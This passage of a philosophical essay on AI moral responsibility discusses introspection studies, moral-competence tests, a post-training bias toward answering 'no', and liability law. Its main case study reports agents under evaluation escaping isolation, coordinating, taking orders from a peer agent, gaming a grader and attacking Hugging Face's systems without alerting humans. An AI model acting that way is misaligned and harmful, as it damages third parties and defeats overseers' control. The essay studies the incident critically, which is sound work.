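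This is a clear but narrow case of a false self-report. People can't say how their brains judge distance either, but they can still reflect on whether to cross the road. It would be more worrying if a model were equally wrong about why it recommended a medicine, and the work on hints in reasoning traces suggests that models do make this sort of error.

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues found some evidence that a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on records of that behaviour can. They trained several models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second letter of the reply, and trained other models to predict the same features from records of the first models' behaviour. Llama 3 70B predicted itself correctly about 48% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly about 32%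 of the time. When the researchers retrained a model so that its behaviour changed, its predictions about itself shifted towards the new behaviour.

So the models were relying on more than an outside observer could learn from the same records. The simplest explanation is that a model works out what it would answer and then reports the second letter, much as a person asked what she would say to "What is 7 times 8?" does the multiplication. That is close to Moran's transparency, but it involves no judgement about whether the answer is good. The models' advantage over an outside observer didn't extend to more complex tasks.

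In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey at Anthropic tested more directly whether models can detect their own internal states. He identified the pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the network while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never claimed to notice one when he had added nothing. It sometimes reported an injected thought before it had written anything related to the concept, so it can't have inferred the answer from its own output.

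A 20% success rate is too low for anyone to rely on such reports. The mechanism may also detect only unusual activity, which would not help a model recognise the ordinary states that guide its answers.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to Anscombe's concerns. He made it look as though the model had replied to a prompt with an irrelevant word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to its earlier internal states, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it would invent a reason for choosing it. This counts against Keshet's claim that a model's computation involves no self-reference, since the answer depended partly on the model's own earlier states. The experiment also shows how easily an experimenter can make a model claim an action it never chose.

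Both studies used models that their developers have since replaced, and neither gave a model the chance to act on what it detected. An experimenter could extend them to test Korsgaard's requirement by injecting an inclination to flatter the user. If the model noticed the inclination, judged that it had no good reason to flatter anyone and gave a franker answer as a result, that would be good evidence of reflection, especially if it did not resist harmless inclinations too. If it reported the inclination accurately but flattered the user anyway, it would be like the friend who correctly predicts that he will gamble his money away.

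## Do predictive systems act on moral reasons, and who answers for harm?

On most of the views of responsibility described earlier, a system can be blameworthy only if it responds to moral reasons. A model that resists an inclination to flatter a user may do so only because its developers penalised flattery, and not because flattery might lead her to put her savings into a hopeless business. Researchers have several ways of testing whether models respond to moral reasons. They can also study a real case from July 2026, in which agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into another company's computers and left long reasoning traces.

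### Good answers and good reasons

Most tests of a model's morals present a dilemma and check whether the model gives the verdict people give. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviews 69 papers on the subject and objects that such tests may miss the reasoning a model needs when it advises people or acts for them. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, by Julia Haas and colleagues (2026), distinguishes *moral performance*, producing morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, producing them because of the morally relevant considerations.

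Suppose two models both advise a nurse to report a colleague who has been taking painkillers from the ward. The first does so because patients are going without the painkillers, and the second does so because stories about missing drugs usually end with a report. If the nurse adds that the pills had expired and the hospital had asked the colleague to remove them, only the first model will change its advice.

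Moral competence is hard to measure for several reasons. A model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments, which Haas and colleagues call the *facsimile problem* (*Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, 2026). Moral questions also involve many considerations at once, including some that should not affect the answer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the roadmap's warning that one model can answer from incompatible moral standpoints. For example, it might advise one user to tell a kind lie and tell another that lying is always wrong.

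Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, scored models on their reasoning as well as their verdicts. They tested whether a model could find the relevant features of a case, weigh them, give reasons, reach a coherent judgement and notice missing information. On the usual short vignettes, the models generally did better than people with no training in philosophy. When the researchers buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than those people. Short vignettes leave out nearly all irrelevant details, so their writers have already done part of the work of identifying what is morally relevant.

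*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that critics have underrated the models. Marking schemes that leading models wrote for analyses of moral cases covered 83–89% of the considerations in human-written ones. This is good evidence that models can identify moral considerations when asked, but weaker evidence that those considerations guide what the models do, because a person can list every reason against drunk driving and still do it.

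### A bias towards "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that a model's answer can depend on something that can't be a reason. In their first study, they gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. Where self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models' answers were more altruistic than people's. Where costs and benefits conflicted with a moral rule, the models usually favoured doing nothing. People also tend to prefer inaction, a tendency called *omission bias*, but the models' bias was stronger.

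A second study, with nearly 500 people, confirmed this. It also found that most of the models tended to answer "no", while people did not. Rewording a question could therefore change a model's advice even when the choice was the same. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheung and colleagues name GPT-4o as the only model without this tendency.

Omission bias, a preference for not acting, is not clear evidence of incompetence. Many philosophers think killing someone is worse than letting them die, so a person with this bias may be responding to a genuine reason, even if she gives it too much weight. But the fact that an answer would be "no" is not a reason to give it.

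According to 404 Media, the bias probably comes from post-training. Rewarding models for refusing harmful requests may also make them more likely to answer "no" when there is nothing to refuse. Developers have since replaced the models in the study and may have corrected the bias, so researchers would have to repeat the test on current models.

### Telling a reason from its wording

An experimenter could measure both influences by varying a morally relevant fact and the wording separately. Suppose a pharmacist asks a model whether to tell a patient's sister about his diagnosis. The patient has agreed to this in half the prompts but not in the others. The pharmacist asks either "Should I tell her?" or "Should I keep it from her?" The table gives invented figures for how often the model advises telling her.

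| | "Should I tell her?" | "Should I keep it from her?" |
|---|---|---|
| He has agreed | 60% | 100% |
| He has not agreed | 0% | 40% |

The average effect of the patient's agreement is

$$\frac{(60 - 0) + (100 - 40)}{2} = 60 \text{ points}$$

and the average effect of the wording is

$$\frac{(100 - 60) + (40 - 0)}{2} = 40 \text{ points}$$

This model is sensitive to consent, but it also has a strong bias towards "no". If it responded only to consent, the effects would be 100 and 0.

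Even an effect of 100 points might come from the word "agreed" rather than from the patient's consent. The experimenter should add prompts in which the patient consents without that word, perhaps by asking the pharmacist to ring his sister with the results. Other prompts should contain the word without the consent, such as one in which he has agreed only to a blood test. If the advice depended on consent in all of these prompts, the model would very probably be responding to the reason. Researchers could check further by finding the internal state that represents consent and changing it to see whether the advice changes.

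This would still test only the advice a system gives. An agent with a difficult task and the means to cheat might not follow the advice it would give someone else.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including reasoning traces.

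Many agents had tasks that they could not complete as instructed. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. Most of the agents had already got the answer they needed by cheating, but they expected an automatic grader to notice. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they got the answer, so the attack did not improve their scores.

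METR's evidence from August suggests that the agents considered what they were doing cheating, though Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they may not have. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", and METR found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of its task. At least in the thin sense of "know", these agents knew two of the particulars on Aristotle's list: what they were doing and to whom. They were wrong about the grader, but that does not excuse them, just as finding the safe empty does not excuse a burglar.

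Moral objections sometimes seemed to stop the agents. OpenAI quotes one that called the intrusion "clearly unethical" and took no part. Another had credentials that would have let it delete some of Hugging Face's machines but held back because of the ethical risks, although it continued the intrusion. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of some data to ask for access, another vetoed it as manipulative, and the email was never sent.

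But METR found that ethical doubts rarely made much difference. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and went on anyway, commenting, "However task impossible, peers doing it." Agents considered alerting a human in only three to six transcripts, and none tried to.

Fischer and Ravizza require a mechanism to act on a good reason in only one possible case, and some of these agents seem to have done so in actual cases. This is not very reassuring, because about 95% of the agents were copies of a single model, and the same weights produced both refusals and attacks. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual prompt and software. The prompt may have given the model a reason to hold back, or it may have been a cue the model associated with good behaviour. Rewording the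 prompt, as with the pharmacist's question, would help to show which explanation is right.

In another case, an agent wrote that it should not harm real systems without authorisation, and paused. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. The first agent seems to have responded to a real consideration, the need for permission, but it accepted permission from an agent with no right to give it.

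It is harder to say whether the agents responded to any reason *as* a moral one. Most of the doubts that OpenAI and METR quote are about scope and permission, and an agent might raise those only because breaking the rules could make it fail the task. The decision not to delete machines and the veto on the email look more like concern for the people affected. Some agents also gave up their own chance of success to help the others. Loyalty to partners in wrongdoing may be a kind of virtue, but it shouldn't outweigh what the agents owe anyone the wrongdoing harms.

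These conclusions depend heavily on the traces, which can leave out what produced an action. METR also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. It warns that they often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agents they were studying. A more direct test would be to delete an agent's ethical objection from its trace and see whether it then joined the attack. That would come close to List's test of causal control. However, OpenAI says it has deactivated and encrypted the model chiefly responsible and that even its own researchers can't use it, so nobody can currently run the test on that model.

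### Who answered for it

OpenAI answered for the attack, at least in public. It said the incident should never have occurred, admitted missing early signs, and temporarily paused some training. It also said it would train models to stop safely when a task is impossible. Deactivating the model was a way to contain it, which Floridi and Sanders would call holding the model accountable but not responsible.

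Some philosophers think that sometimes nobody deserves the blame when a machine that learns causes harm. In 2004 Andreas Matthias called this a *responsibility gap*. He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, and that the makers of a learning machine can't fully predict or control its behaviour. If the machine can't be responsible either, nobody is.

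In 2007, Robert Sparrow asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon killed soldiers who had surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets, and the officer who sent it didn't choose the targets. Punishing the machine would make no sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths.

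The Hugging Face case seems to fit the pattern, since nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack, and they escaped partly through previously unknown flaws. But people can control a risk without controlling the act that results from it. The owner of a dog that has already bitten two people doesn't control the third bite, but she decides whether to take it to a playground without a muzzle.

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their testing environments. By OpenAI's own account, an internal team had seen an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet, as early as late May. The company also had a system for monitoring reasoning traces but had not applied it to these tests. It estimates that the system's current version would have alerted security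 staff more than a day before the breach. Matthias's argument therefore doesn't excuse OpenAI, because its staff could have reduced the risk without being able to predict this particular attack.

It may still be impossible to find one person who deserves most of the blame. OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the agents' messages were. Each person may have a reasonable excuse even though the company as a whole had the information it needed. Political theorists call this the *problem of many hands*, and it also arises in hospitals and ministries that use no AI.

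Other harms have no culprit. If a company had taken every reasonable precaution and its agents still escaped through an unknown flaw, perhaps nobody would be to blame, just as we accept that nobody is to blame when a patient dies of an allergy that no test could have revealed. Sparrow's view that someone must be responsible is more plausible for killing in war than for a mistake in an invoice, where the client mainly needs the money back.

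### What courts can settle

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for its chatbot's error without deciding whether a machine can be responsible. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about fares, and it replied that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow this. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages. It called the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada did not explain how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal ruled without establishing whether it was a language model.

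Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred one defence in lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by an AI system. Defendants who developed, modified or used the system can't argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm", according to the Civil Code text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). They can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm.

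The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology relied on this law when it sued OpenAI in September 2026 over the attack. It accuses OpenAI of knowingly accessing Hugging Face's computers without permission, or causing someone else to. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Proving that OpenAI acted knowingly may be difficult, because the company says it connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. The law prevents the company from blaming its agents, but that doesn't mean the company knew whatever its agents registered.

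In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil explains why the victim of such an attack might struggle to win a lawsuit. If an employee had broken in to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would be liable even if it had hired and trained the employee carefully. But courts don't treat AI agents as employees, so Hugging Face would probably have to prove that OpenAI's staff were negligent.

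If courts did treat agents like employees, they would have to ask what the agents were trying to do. Weil gives the example of a nightclub, which is liable for a bouncer who handles a customer too roughly at the door but not for one who leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. He thinks the agents were like the rough bouncer, because they were working toward a high score on the test OpenAI had set. METR later reported that some agents had put their own tasks aside to help the group, which complicates the comparison. A company might then escape liability because its agents had strayed further from their instructions, which seems the wrong way round.

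Weil would prefer a rule like the one for keepers of wild animals, who must pay for any damage even if they were careful. A court could then compensate the victim without finding anybody at fault or asking whether the agents intended harm. Even without such a rule, companies will find it harder to claim they couldn't have foreseen the harm. In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, the law professor Ryan Calo says proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

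### How people assign blame

Judges and juries may also react differently when a machine has done the harm. *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (Yochanan Bigman and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies in which people read about sex discrimination in hiring by either a person or an algorithm. People were less outraged when an algorithm had made the decisions, and less likely to hold the organisation responsible. The researchers attributed the difference in outrage to people being less inclined to think that an algorithm was motivated by prejudice.

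Strawson would have expected the weaker outrage, since he thought resentment was a response to ill will. But it's hard to justify blaming the organisation less, because whether an algorithm has prejudices has no bearing on whether managers tested it before using it to reject applicants. The finding suggests that a company could benefit from people thinking "the AI did it" even where the law doesn't allow that defence.

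The studies were about hiring, and people may judge an agent that writes "clearly unethical" in its reasoning trace quite differently from a program that ranks applicants. An experimenter could describe the Hugging Face attack to several groups, varying whether the agents had written down moral objections and whether the company had ignored earlier warnings. If people blamed the company less when the agents had objected, even when it had ignored the same warnings, they would be treating blame as a fixed amount to divide between the company and the agents.
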